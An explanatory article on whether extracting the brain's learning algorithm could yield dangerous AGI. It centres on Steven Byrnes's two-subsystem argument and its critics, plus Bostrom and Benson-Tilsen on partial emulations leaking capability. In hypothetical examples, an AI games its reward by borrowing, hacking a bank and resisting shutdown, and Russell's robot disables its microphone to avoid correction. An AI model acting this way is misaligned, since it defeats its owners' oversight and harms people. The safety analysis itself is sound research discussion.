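# Extracting a General Learning Algorithm from Brain Data as a Route to Dangerous AI

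## What extracting a learning algorithm from a brain would involve

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes itself through experience. Every animal that learns has at least one, and it determines which connections in the nervous tissue strengthen and which weaken after the animal has found food or burnt a paw. Extracting the algorithm from a brain means working out that procedure from measurements of the tissue and rewriting it as a computer program. Some researchers fear that such a program, run on enough hardware, would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people at most mental work, and that it would arrive before anyone knew how to control it, while others hope for such a program. No one has yet shown such an algorithm, but in 2026 two organisations, Flourish and the Astera Institute, made the search for one a funded programme.

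The scenario has five steps. Someone measures a brain, infers from the measurements how its connections change with experience, abstracts a procedure from the biology, writes it as software, and scales the software up with more simulated neurons, more data and faster machines. Most of the danger and most of the benefit come at the last step, so it is important to know what would count as failure at the earlier steps.

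Measurement fails if no instrument can record the quantities that matter. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a hypothetical case in which fully explaining how brain activity causes behaviour requires recording a large fraction of a person's neurons at once while stimulating another large set. If light were the only way to do both, the experiment might be physically impossible. Inference can fail in a way that is harder to notice, because excellent measurements could still be equally consistent with several accounts of how connections change.

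Abstraction fails if it copies the tissue accurately without explaining how it works. The New Atlantis, covering the 2009 Singularity Summit, doubted that replicating something at a very low level would reveal its higher-level structure, and complained that the people promising this had never explained how it would happen. For example, a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and nothing marks which of them take part in learning and which do routine maintenance.

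Programming fails if the code runs but doesn't learn, perhaps because the description left out something the brain already had, such as an inborn drive or a body. Scaling fails if the program learns what a mouse learns but doesn't improve with more neurons and data. It also fails, for practical purposes, if the program improves but never overtakes existing AI.

Failure at an early step would not necessarily end the project, though. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that builders could fill the gaps in their understanding with their own algorithms that do the same job differently. Someone might therefore complete the final step while only partly understanding the brain, which makes this route harder to forecast.

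### The algorithm and the trained model

A child raised in Lisbon learns Portuguese, and one raised in Osaka learns Japanese. By adulthood their brains differ in a vast number of connections, but as far as anyone can tell, they learned in the same way. If they had been swapped at birth, each would have learned the other's language. Their shared way of learning is the learning algorithm, and the adult brain, with its particular connections and their strengths, is the trained model. Similarly, in AI, one training program can produce a chess player or a translator, depending on the data, and the trained model is the file of numbers (the "weights") that remains when training stops.

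A perfect working copy of the Lisbon adult's connections would speak Portuguese, whereas a copy of the learning algorithm would start with no language but could learn either one, and presumably much else. Both the fear and the hope rest on that generality. The example also suggests why the algorithm is hard to identify. A snapshot of an adult brain records the outcome of learning, and many procedures could have led to the same outcome.

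"Learning algorithm" is shorthand for three things. The architecture is what kinds of units there are and which can connect to which. The objective is the quantity that learning increases or decreases, such as reward or prediction error. The learning rule, which neuroscientists also call a plasticity rule, determines how a single connection changes, given the activity at its two ends and any other signals that reach it. Nobody wrote down any of these for the brain, whereas engineers chose all three for language models: a network design called the transformer, the objective of predicting the next word, and a rule that adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

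The best-known proposal for a brain's learning rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb put forward in words in 1949, fits on one line:

Δw = η · x · y

Here Δw is the change in a connection's strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is a small number that sets the pace. Neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. On its own this rule takes no account of whether things went well, so later versions multiply in another factor:

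Δw = η · M · x · y

M is a signal broadcast across many synapses, positive after a reward and negative after a disappointment. The chemical dopamine is the usual candidate. Every active connection receives the same signal, although only some of them contributed to the outcome. Working out which connections should change, and by how much, is called the credit assignment problem. AI systems solve it with backpropagation, which uses calculus to compute each weight's share of the error. Researchers haven't settled how brains solve it. A rule that solved it well using only signals available to a real synapse would be the most valuable thing an extraction could yield.

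### What the instruments measure

The evidence for all this is neural data, and it comes in kinds that overlap surprisingly little.

Electrodes measure voltage. A fine probe in the tissue records the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons, timed to within a fraction of a millisecond. A patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed onto a single cell, also records the smaller currents between spikes. However, it can follow only one neuron or a small group, as Eth notes, and it records only a few signals from them.

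Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that rushes into a neuron when it fires. Researchers load the cells with a molecule that glows in the presence of calcium and film them through a microscope. They can watch thousands of neurons in a living animal as it behaves, but the glow lags behind the spikes and blurs together those that are close in time.

Researchers use electron microscopes to map the brain's wiring. The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman uses a machine, which Nautilus compares to a deli slicer, that cuts brain tissue into sections 30 nanometres thick and lays them on a conveyor of tape. The tape then goes onto silicon wafers and into the microscope, which produces images detailed enough to show individual synapses. By following each neuron from slice to slice, researchers build a connectome, a map of the tissue's neurons and the synapses between them. Because the tissue is dead when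 it is imaged, the map shows its structure but not its activity.

Gene-expression atlases record which genes are active in which cells, and so which receptors and channels each cell can make. Researchers use them to sort neurons into types, and the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reports steady progress in this work. The atlases contain information about the brain's inherited design but almost none about what any one animal has learned.

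Different kinds of brain data inform different parts of the algorithm. A connectome is mainly evidence about architecture. Recordings made while an animal learns are evidence about the learning rule and, less directly, about the objective. The most direct evidence would come from tracking the strength of every synapse in a sizeable circuit during learning, but no instrument can do this. Hospital brain scanners don't help here because MRI is far too coarse to resolve single cells.

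The brain's scale is another obstacle. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an estimated 100 trillion synapses, according to the Allen Institute's *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain*, and even the list of cell types is incomplete. Eth also describes processes that spike counts and wiring maps don't capture. Neurons compute inside their own branches, respond to some 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so familiar ones, and affect their neighbours through local electric fields without synapses. No one knows how much of this belongs to the learning algorithm. If most of it does, researchers have barely begun to take the measurements they would need.

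### Emulation, inspiration and chips

Extracting a learning algorithm from a brain is easy to confuse with three other projects. The first is whole brain emulation, in which a program reproduces a particular brain well enough to behave as that person or animal over long periods. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) distinguished scanning a brain to understand it from scanning a brain to "download" it. Emulation copies the trained model, including its memories. The copy would have to keep learning, so it would contain the learning algorithm, but in principle its makers need not know what that algorithm is.

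In practice, people trying to emulate a brain would probably come to understand how it learns. Kurzweil (2005) argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that nobody could tell which molecular details an upload must preserve without first understanding how the brain works. He therefore expected machines with human-level intelligence to come before uploaded people, and he expected the computing power for an upload to become affordable about a decade after the power for a functional imitation. If he was right about the order, an emulation project would discover much of the brain's learning algorithm along the way, even if nobody was looking for it.

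AI that is loosely inspired by the brain already exists. Artificial neural networks took from biology the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, and some image-recognition networks took a rough layout from the visual system. But the procedure that trains them came from mathematics and engineering rather than from brain data, so today's networks are not an instance of the five-step chain, despite their name.

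Carver Mead and colleagues at Caltech built neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the mixed digital and analog behaviour of nerve tissue. Kurzweil admired them for being highly parallel. Such a chip might run an extracted algorithm with less electricity than an ordinary processor would need to run it, but it does not help researchers find the algorithm.

Eth uses "neuromorphic" in a different sense, for one of three routes to human-level AI. In de novo AGI, programmers devise algorithms for intelligence from scratch, roughly as the AI industry does now. In neuromorphic AGI, researchers study the human brain and copy certain key features of its design. In whole brain emulation, they scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it. Extracting a learning algorithm belongs to the neuromorphic route and doesn't require a special chip. Eth, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom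 before him, thinks this route is the least safe. He also allows for intermediate cases, such as a simulation of a generic human brain, which would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation.

The division is useful because, in Eth's account, neuromorphic AGI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain and emulation needs more understanding of its details. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes, which do not yet exist and would have to be small enough to observe the chemistry of synapses inside a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that automated slicing and scanning, together with laboratory experiments on living neurons, would be enough, but Eth doubts it. He thinks general principles might be enough for neuromorphic AGI, and that cruder tools might find them. If so, someone could extract a learning algorithm with instruments far too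 crude for emulating a brain.

### Kurzweil's forecast and the complexity brake

Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the idea. In 2001 he estimated that the full contents of a human brain come to thousands of trillions of bytes, while the genome that specifies its initial design holds about a billion, most of them redundant. He reckoned that a hundred million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time, would be enough to describe that design, and that experience supplies the rest of the brain's contents. He concluded that an engineer can ignore most individual connections and recover the much smaller design, which is highly repetitive within each region. Once researchers understood a region's algorithms, he thought, they could refine and extend them, and run them on electronics more than ten million times faster than neurons.

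The genome's byte count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a genome builds a brain only inside a cell and a developing body, which contribute a great deal that is not in the sequence. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) discusses an exchange of posts in which Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued about the brain's complexity. The comparison is still fair evidence that the instructions for building a learner are far smaller than everything the learner comes to know.

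Kurzweil's working example was a program by Lloyd Watts that modelled a large part of the human auditory system. It followed five parallel pathways from the inner ear inward and could locate and identify sounds in real time, much as a listener does. Watts had reverse-engineered the processing of sound, but a program can process sound without containing the procedure by which a brain learns to hear. Kurzweil also did not expect one master algorithm, and in Edge's *One Half an Argument* he wrote of hundreds of brain regions, each with its own methods. He still made bold forecasts in the 2005 book, predicting brain-scanning nanobots by the late 2020s and, by 2029, a simulation of human intelligence able to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell machine from person in conversation.

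Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also founded the Allen Institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that fast hardware is not enough without software, which must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science advances in irregular jumps and that even an excellent scan would be of little use to people who did not know how the scanned parts behave.

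Their argument rested on what they called the complexity brake, the idea that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes with approval in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain, in which evolution and environment have refined every circuit individually. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had a related worry. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he estimated that working through the interactions among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take something like 10 million years, assuming steady improvement of the Moore's-law kind. He also noted that engineers handle large circuits by grouping components into modules, and that if brains are modular too, nobody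 has to consider every interaction.

AI Impacts objects that Allen's case is qualitative. Without comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI, slow progress and a long way to go don't show whether a goal will be met by a given date. That seems right, and the part of his argument about building AI from scratch has held up worst, because most of the progress since 2011 has come from that approach. The complexity brake is a better argument, but its strength depends on how much of the brain one has to understand. Kurzweil's timeline, in the words of the article that *Existential risk from AI* excerpts, required faster progress on "every facet of the human brain". Extracting a learning algorithm might require much less. If a compact procedure produced most of the brain's individually refined circuits, their intricacy is part of the trained model, and an engineer doesn't have to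 understand it. If evolution shaped them one by one, there may be no compact procedure to extract.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes seriously the idea of a compact learning procedure in the brain, and believes that whoever works it out will have the core of a powerful AI that is hard to control. Another worry is that partial brain emulations, software that captures some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole mind, might provide dangerous capabilities long before anyone could emulate a person. The people now funding the search think the algorithm is worth looking for deliberately. Many AI researchers think the question hardly matters, because AI has come this far without the brain's algorithm and may never need it.

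## The case that the route is real and dangerous

Byrnes's argument has four premises. First, most of the human brain learns from scratch. Second, its learning algorithm is far simpler than the brain that runs it. Third, once researchers understand that algorithm, some will try almost immediately to build superhuman AI with it. Fourth, the innate drives that make most people care about each other are in a separate part of the brain, which researchers will probably understand later. If all four are true, people will probably know how to build a machine that learns as well as a person before they know how to make it care about anyone.

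He first set this out in early 2022, in a series of posts called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The core of the argument is in the third post, *Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026.

### A brain in two parts

A system learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs start out useless and become useful only through what it takes in. Examples include a neural network with random weights and a blank memory stick. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume works like this, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls this part the learning subsystem. The genome fixes its architecture and learning rules, so it isn't a blank slate. But its connection strengths start out random, so at first it can produce little more than twitches.

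The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, which is code that carries out a specific requirement, such as attaching an extra form to a Texan company's tax return. Getting goosebumps when cold is a rule of this kind. Some rules have several effects, as when an underfed animal feels hungry, finds food more rewarding, becomes less fertile and grows less sensitive to pain.

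The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. In the rule Δw = η · M · x · y, M ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason humans and squirrels end up behaving so differently, even though their cortices learn in roughly similar ways. The squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in autumn, and the human's rewards high social status. He admits this is oversimplified.

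The division would explain why mammals process vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden cites the duplication as an example of clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks it is unavoidable. A mouse has to run the first time it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is probably a bird. Its visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, and therefore can't wire them to the circuit for running away. The detector has to be in tissue that develops the same way in every mouse.

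Byrnes cites the learning subsystem's size as part of his evidence that it matters most for intelligence. The telencephalon, which overlaps with much of it, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The pattern is suggestive, but volume is a crude guide to importance. The cerebellum also belongs to the learning subsystem and may contain half the brain's cells, yet Byrnes points out that some people born without one have jobs and live independently. He thinks it mainly compensates for slow nerve signals by predicting what they will be a fraction of a second later.

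Neuroscientists disagree about the first premise. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the 2026 revision, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the probable supporters. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's two-part account a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. The opponents he lists include evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Others think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so that it can do useful things from birth. If either group is right, an engineer would need to copy the starting point that evolution provided as well as the learning rule.

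### From a simple algorithm to an attempt at AGI

Byrnes responds to the complexity brake by arguing that building brain-like AGI takes far less understanding than explaining the brain. His 2022 summary, *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, compares building it to training a convolutional network, a standard type of image-recognition program. Programmers can train one to tell dog breeds apart without understanding its millions of weights or the physics of the transistors it runs on. He thinks much of cognitive science studies the brain's equivalent of the trained model, and much of cell biology studies the equivalent of the transistors.

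He adds that a builder can leave some parts out. For example, no one will need to decode the brainstem circuit that triggers vomiting and contracts the right muscles in sequence to build an intelligent machine.

Even a simple learning algorithm could be harder to find in the brain than the comparison with programming suggests. Engineers designed the convolutional network, so they know which facts about the computer they can ignore. Researchers studying a synapse have no design to consult, so they can't tell in advance which facts about it to ignore.

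He expects people to use the algorithm as soon as they have it, because AI researchers already work that way, since impressive results bring publications, jobs and grants. Someone would still have to debug the algorithm, adapt it to fast chips and train it, but he thinks this would add only a couple of years. He guesses that by then the world will have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AGIs.

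Much of the work might also attract little attention. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Byrnes said that the main step remaining before dangerous AI is for researchers to experiment with small models and publish what they find. He therefore doubts that limits on large training runs, which campaigners for a pause in AI development favour, would prevent it. All this makes early attempts likely, but it doesn't establish whether they would quickly produce something superhuman.

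### Why the cortex would come first

The cortex looks like an easier target because so much of it repeats. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million small columns of cells, most with around six layers, connected in broadly similar ways. If the similarity reflects a shared algorithm, which not everyone accepts, someone who learns how one patch works will also understand much of the rest.

By contrast, the steering subsystem has to be understood piece by piece. Byrnes estimates that it contains the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of lines of code, and understanding the line for hunger helps little with understanding the line for laughter. Researchers study these circuits one cell group at a time, tracing its inputs and outputs, checking which genes are active in it, and switching it on and off to see what the animal does. In one such project, researchers found a group of cells in the mouse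 hypothalamus that becomes more active over days of isolation, and another group that quietens the first when a companion touches the mouse. Byrnes has proposed that a similar group of cells produces laughter in humans, but as far as he knows nobody has looked for it.

Researchers who think in terms of algorithms tend to study the cortex, because it looks like something a programmer could write down, while the hypothalamus mostly attracts people interested in particular behaviours or hormones. Byrnes thinks more neuroscientists should ask which parts of the brain run learning algorithms and which don't, a distinction that is obvious to anyone writing the code.

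A builder would still need a steering subsystem, since a learner without any drives would have no reason to explore. But Byrnes suspects that it needs only a few drives. Curiosity is probably one of them, and AI researchers already know how to program it. An artificial curiosity drive helped them solve *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. A drive to attend to human speech may be another, and it would only require a program that can tell speech from other sounds. Both drives might be needed only early in training. If this is right, builders can skip most of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including whatever circuits make people kind.

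This prediction about the order of discoveries is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that funding and research fashions stay roughly as they are. A large effort to map the hypothalamus, which Byrnes would like to see, could change the order.

### A reward that is easy to write and wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. Byrnes thinks the brain does a version of this with an "actor" and a "critic". A person has the idea of opening the window, which comes from the cortex. The striatum supplies a guess, based on past experience, about whether this is a good idea. The hypothalamus and brainstem then provide the actual reward, which corrects the guess for next time. In a standard textbook version, the correction is:

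δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's earlier estimate of the total reward to come, V(s′) is its current estimate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the program becomes more likely to repeat what it did. The critic's estimates can become very sophisticated, but they are all estimates of future r, so whoever defines r strongly influences what the system learns to pursue.

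Byrnes's example is an AI whose job is to increase a company's bank balance. The obvious reward is the change in the balance each week:

r = (balance this week) − (balance last week)

Ignoring γ, the rewards over a year add up to the final balance minus the starting balance. Suppose honest trading brings in £1,000 a week, for a score of 52,000 over 52 weeks. While the program is not very capable, that may be the best it can do, and its owners are delighted. Later it discovers that a £200,000 loan adds 200,000 to its score when the money arrives, because the formula ignores debt. It then learns enough about computers to consider breaking into the bank. A 5% chance of adding £10 million that way is worth 500,000 on average, almost ten times the score from a year of honest trading.

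Now suppose the owners notice and plan to switch the program off after week 10. It would lose 42 weeks of trading, or 42,000 points, so any plan that keeps it running and loses fewer points than that scores better. The reward therefore gives the program a reason to preserve itself, even though nobody wrote in a drive to do so. Very many other rewards would do the same, which is why AI safety researchers call the tendency instrumental convergence.

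The owners could subtract debts from the balance so that borrowing no longer raises it, but stolen money would still count. If they also penalised theft, they would need code that recognises every form of it, including ones they haven't thought of. Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a brilliant solution from a loophole, so a program that is good at finding brilliant solutions will also be good at finding loopholes.

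Chatbot developers avoid some of this by training a second network on human ratings and using its output as the reward. Byrnes thinks this works partly because they limit how hard the chatbot can pursue that reward. Without the limits, today's models tend to produce high-scoring nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. He told Shapira that a better planner would find the flaws in the learned reward and make plans to exploit them in the real world.

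The danger depends on the system's preferences. In the revised series, Byrnes says instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future, especially the distant future. A system that cared only about following rules in the present would have little reason to gather power. But he thinks it would also achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon build one that achieved more. People have both kinds of preference, and he hopes an AI could too.

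### Why human social instincts can't simply be added

An obvious remedy would be to copy the human drives along with the algorithm, and Byrnes is himself trying to work out how those drives operate. He thinks builders will reach AGI without them because intelligence doesn't require them. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths can master science and language and carry out elaborate plans. They can also answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being moved by the answers. He grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, and he bases part of his case on people he has known. The example still shows that a person can be highly capable with very little compassion.

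He also doesn't think kindness would emerge from intelligence alone. If the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero whatever it did, it would keep making random moves and would never "start fighting for justice". In his view, an AI brought up among kind people would learn a lot about kindness but would still need a reason to be kind.

Supplying the reason is difficult in the same way as in the case of the mouse and the bird. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to feel rewarded when its friends are happy. The AI will learn the concept "friend" as a pattern of connections that nobody chose and that differs from one AI to the next. The programmer can't write a reward that refers to that pattern before it exists. Humans evolved some way around this, perhaps starting from simple cues such as faces and touch, but no one knows how the brain gets from those cues to guilt about letting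 a friend down.

Looking inside the AI for the pattern after it has formed might help, and Byrnes supports that research, but he doubts it would be enough by itself. Researchers might have to check millions of learned concepts, many of them hard to put into words, and the concepts would keep changing as the system learned.

Even with a complete description of human social instincts, developers would have to choose which ones to copy. Byrnes points out that these instincts include spite and bloodlust as well as compassion, so a faithful copy might not be safe in a system far more powerful than a person. He also expects developers to put off the whole problem, because solving it would not improve their systems' performance.

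### Byrnes's timelines

As of January 2026, Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning subsystem well enough for AGI within a decade or two, though it might take longer. Working out the few drives an AGI needs to function might take years, or a competent researcher might get them right after a couple of tries. Adding time for engineering and training, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), though he says it might come sooner or later than that.

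He gives no date for understanding the rest of the steering subsystem, saying only that the circuits may turn out to be a "frightfully complicated mess". His claim that kindness will come too late therefore depends on his views about researchers' incentives and the circuits' complexity, rather than on a comparison of two forecasts.

The 2026 edition added the overall forecast and much of the discussion of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Byrnes accepts that these models often follow instructions sensibly, which he attributes to their having learned mostly by imitating human writing. He argues that brain-like AGI would learn differently and would not inherit this benefit. He also gives more reasons to think that friendship and justice depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem just as hunger does, and he now treats reward function design as a research priority in its own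 right.

He told Shapira that writing a reward function that makes a brain-like AGI capable is not that hard, but writing one that makes it safe is much harder. He expects language models to stall before they become truly dangerous, although he called this a research bet and did not ask others to rely on it. Asked for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe in his lifetime, he said about 90%, but admitted that he had more or less made the number up.

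### Jeff Hawkins's reply, and Byrnes's answer

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who co-founded Numenta to figure out how the cortex works, accepts much of Byrnes's neuroscience. Hearing Hawkins on a podcast in about 2019 got Byrnes interested in the brain. Hawkins also divides the brain in two, but calls the parts the "old brain" and the "new brain". Byrnes avoids those terms because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts. Hawkins is more optimistic than Byrnes about finding the algorithm. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* quotes him complaining about people who assume that such a complicated organ can't have a simple explanation.

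In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that intelligent machines do not threaten human survival. He compares the cortex to a map, which people can use for good or harm but which has no goals of its own. He attributes greed and the urge to survive to the old brain, which he does not plan to copy. Engineers would have to give a machine motives deliberately, and he can't see why they would build one that obeyed its first instruction and ignored every later one. To threaten human survival, the machine would also need control of enough of the world's resources to stop people interfering. He thinks ordinary precautions can prevent that, such as requiring several people to launch a nuclear missile. He adds that engineers could build in safeguards, as they do when they fit cars with automatic brakes.

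Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build only a cortex. Hawkins imagines robots building a settlement on Mars, and he says they would need goals or they might lie around in the sun. Something must therefore do the job of the old brain, but Hawkins doesn't explain what code it would run. Simple code couldn't recognise most of what the robot was planning, while code that understood the world as well as the cortex does would need motives of its own, which raises the same problem of how to supply them.

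An AI doesn't need a special design to ignore later instructions either. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot's reward depends only on fetching coffee, and its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot still evaluates its options by whether the coffee arrives, so it does better by switching off its microphone before the owner speaks. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values, but elsewhere that "we", meaning that same model, want a better future and should resist the old brain. If the model has no values, the wish for a better future must come from the old brain too.

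On Numenta's forum, a reader responding to *My "Thousand Brains" book review* dismissed such worries as "Fear, Uncertainty, Doubt". The reader advised Byrnes to study the basal ganglia, explaining that these structures learn from reward and punishment signals that originate elsewhere. That is true, but it supports Byrnes, because someone building an AI has to decide what triggers those signals.

Hawkins's argument would be stronger if a cortex without drives were useful by itself, as a machine that answered questions but had no goals. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about a similar idea. He gave it up partly because people also want machines that act, and partly because he came to believe that rewards guide thought as well as action, by teaching a person which approaches to a hard problem are worth pursuing. Language models give Hawkins some support, since Byrnes himself says they get most of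 their abilities from imitation.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about motivation. Hawkins shows that one component would be harmless, but he expects people to connect it to others and offers no method for making the combination safe. Hawkins's doubt that a machine could seize enough resources to resist its owners is harder to dismiss. Whether it could depends on how capable the machine becomes and how quickly, and no one can predict either from a theory of how the brain divides learning from motivation.

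## The case that partial brain emulations would leak capability first

Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about a machine that someone would build on purpose, while Bostrom worried about one that would arise as a by-product. He thought that people trying to copy a particular person's mind into a computer would probably first produce an AI loosely based on the brain, and that this was the worst kind of AI to get first.

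Bostrom made the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave a short version that year in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. A perfect emulation would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expected a cruder technique to arrive earlier and yield a "distorted human-ish mind". Even before producing such a mind, he wrote, the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

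Bostrom disliked this outcome because a programmer who copies the brain's methods might get a working AI without knowing why it works. He wanted the first builders to be able to prove theorems about how their system would behave as it grew more intelligent.

Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as less safe than both AI written from scratch and full brain emulation. Eth explains that it is messier than from-scratch AI, which makes it harder to give chosen values, and that it lacks the compassion a copied person would have. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve. As an AI's design gets closer to the brain's, its expected safety first falls, because the design gets messier, and then climbs steeply as it approaches a full copy of a person. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve. Bostrom therefore suggested that even people who think emulation is safer than from-scratch AI might do better to promote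 from-scratch AI, since a push for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead.

Another of his reasons was that from-scratch AI would eventually become more powerful than any emulation, so a world that got emulation first would still face a second dangerous transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of this part of the book, lists beliefs that would favour promoting emulation anyway, including pessimism about whether ordinary humans can work out how to control a superintelligent AI. Eth shares some of that pessimism and argues that emulated people, chosen for their ethics and running far faster than biological ones, would have a better chance of getting through the second transition.

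Eth accepts that emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on much of the same research, but he thinks funders can pick technologies that help emulation more. He suggests nanoscale probes, but says they could also reveal the architecture and function of neural circuits, which someone building neuromorphic AI would want to know.

### A benefit that comes only at the end

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, took the argument further in 2026. He thinks a true human emulation would be worth its risks, because the copied person could think faster, improve their own mind and perhaps stop others from building a dangerous AI. He still concludes that research towards emulation does harm by default, because almost all the benefit comes when the project is nearly complete, while the harm starts much earlier. He says that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be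 quite bad. The percentages are figurative, since nobody can measure progress towards emulation that finely.

A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that a project completes an emulation before anyone exploits its partial results, and q the chance that someone exploits them first. If B is the benefit of success and H the harm of a leak, the project is worth funding only if

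p · B > q · H

If a leak would do a tenth as much harm as success would do good, the project is worth funding only when a leak is less than ten times as likely as success. Benson-Tilsen thinks a leak is much more likely than success. He would also reject so low an estimate of the harm, because he expects unaligned AGI to wipe out humanity.

Benson-Tilsen has two main reasons for thinking that leaks are more likely. Emulation has many parts, and researchers can make partial progress on each of them. They will simulate small brains before large ones, repetitive tissue before irregular tissue, and fast electrical signals before the slow chemical changes behind lasting memories. Instruments and models have improved gradually so far, so he considers it very unlikely that a project would spend the first 95% of its time building a scanner, learn nothing about the brain during that time, and then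 get all its data at once.

His other reason is that a human mind is hard to reproduce faithfully. Small abnormalities in a brain can change how a person treats others, so an emulation might have to be accurate in a great many respects to have a decent person's values, but in far fewer to be useful. If so, a project that stalls is likely to have built something that is capable but not very human.

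He defines partial brain emulation broadly. It need not speak or learn, and it could be an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, or even the tools for making one. Partial emulations in this sense will almost certainly come first, but they are much less certain to be dangerous, because a single simulated neuron may be of no use to anyone building AI. Benson-Tilsen replies that partial results which give AI developers nothing can't be much progress toward a powerful mind.

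*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind brain emulation could also do good long before anyone completes an emulation. For instance, it could lead to fast connections between brains and computers, which might help with alignment. That would raise the early part of Benson-Tilsen's curve, but AI developers could still use the same neuroscience.

Some researchers may want others to use what they find. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, an advocate of emulation, describes it as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere", and compares this to chemists borrowing drugs and materials from nature. He sees such reuse as one of the main reasons to emulate brains.

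### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Benson-Tilsen's case is most concrete about what researchers do when they can't measure something. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, says that recording single cells across a human brain will probably never be possible. It recommends first learning in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using those predictions in larger brains. Where the predictions fall short, researchers could use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts until the whole emulation works.

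Suppose a team has copied the fast electrical behaviour of someone's neurons but doesn't know how the synapses change over several hours. The team adds an artificial learning rule and tunes it until the emulation does well on memory tests. The emulation behaves like the original person for the first 30 seconds. After a few weeks, it has learned much of what it knows through a process that no human brain uses, and its values may have drifted too.

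Benson-Tilsen points out that it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to work the way a human does. Filling each gap with machine learning therefore adds capability while weakening the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that it works like a human brain. It also shows others how to take whatever parts of the brain researchers have copied, fill in the rest with machine learning, and keep training.

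Some people hope to skip almost all the biology by recording a person's brain activity and behaviour and training a network to predict both. Byrnes doubts that this would reproduce the person. A childhood memory that never came to mind during the recordings would be missing, and so would much of the activity deep in the brain that governs hunger, pain and other drives. He allows that such a system might still be safer than some other kinds of AI, but thinks the argument for trusting it is much weaker than the one for trusting a copy of someone trustworthy.

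A cautious team could leave learning out and emulate only the fast electrical signals. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, most demonstrations so far do this. An emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

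The leak argument therefore depends most on the learning rules. The memo divides emulation into scanning, which captures one person's connections, and "functionalization", which finds the rules by which neurons compute and change. An AI developer would need only these rules. The memo suggests that most differences between people are in the wiring, so the field might need to work out the rules only once.

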